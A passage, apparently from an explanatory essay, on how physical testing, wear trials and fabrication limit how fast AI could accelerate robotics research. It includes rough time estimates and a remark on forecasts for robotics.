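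Other tests have to happen in the physical world, though more robots can make them quicker. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. At five minutes each, these would take one robot about ten days without a break, or 100 robots two and a half hours. The limit is then how many robots there are and how many people can reset the kitchen, rather than how long each test takes.

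Testing for wear is harder to speed up. If a new robot hand has to survive a million grasps and makes one every three seconds, the test takes 35 days, no matter how intelligent the designer is. Engineers can test many hands at once, but a weakness that appears only after 900,000 grasps will still take a month to find, and the next design will need another month. They can also run the hand faster, but that may break it in ways that ordinary use would not.

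Someone also has to make the hand. An AI could produce 50 designs in an afternoon, but a workshop might need weeks to cut the parts for one of them. Choosing which design to build is the kind of open-ended decision that the agents in the research experiment handled badly. Factories come later and take months or years to build, although better planning and more capable robots could shorten that time.

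Cautious forecasts for robots could therefore be wrong even if the forecasters understand robots very well, because AI may change how quickly people can do robotics research. The size of that change depends mainly on how much of the research is slow physical work, which nobody has measured. That share is likely to fall as engineers find more tests they can trust a simulator to do instead of a robot.
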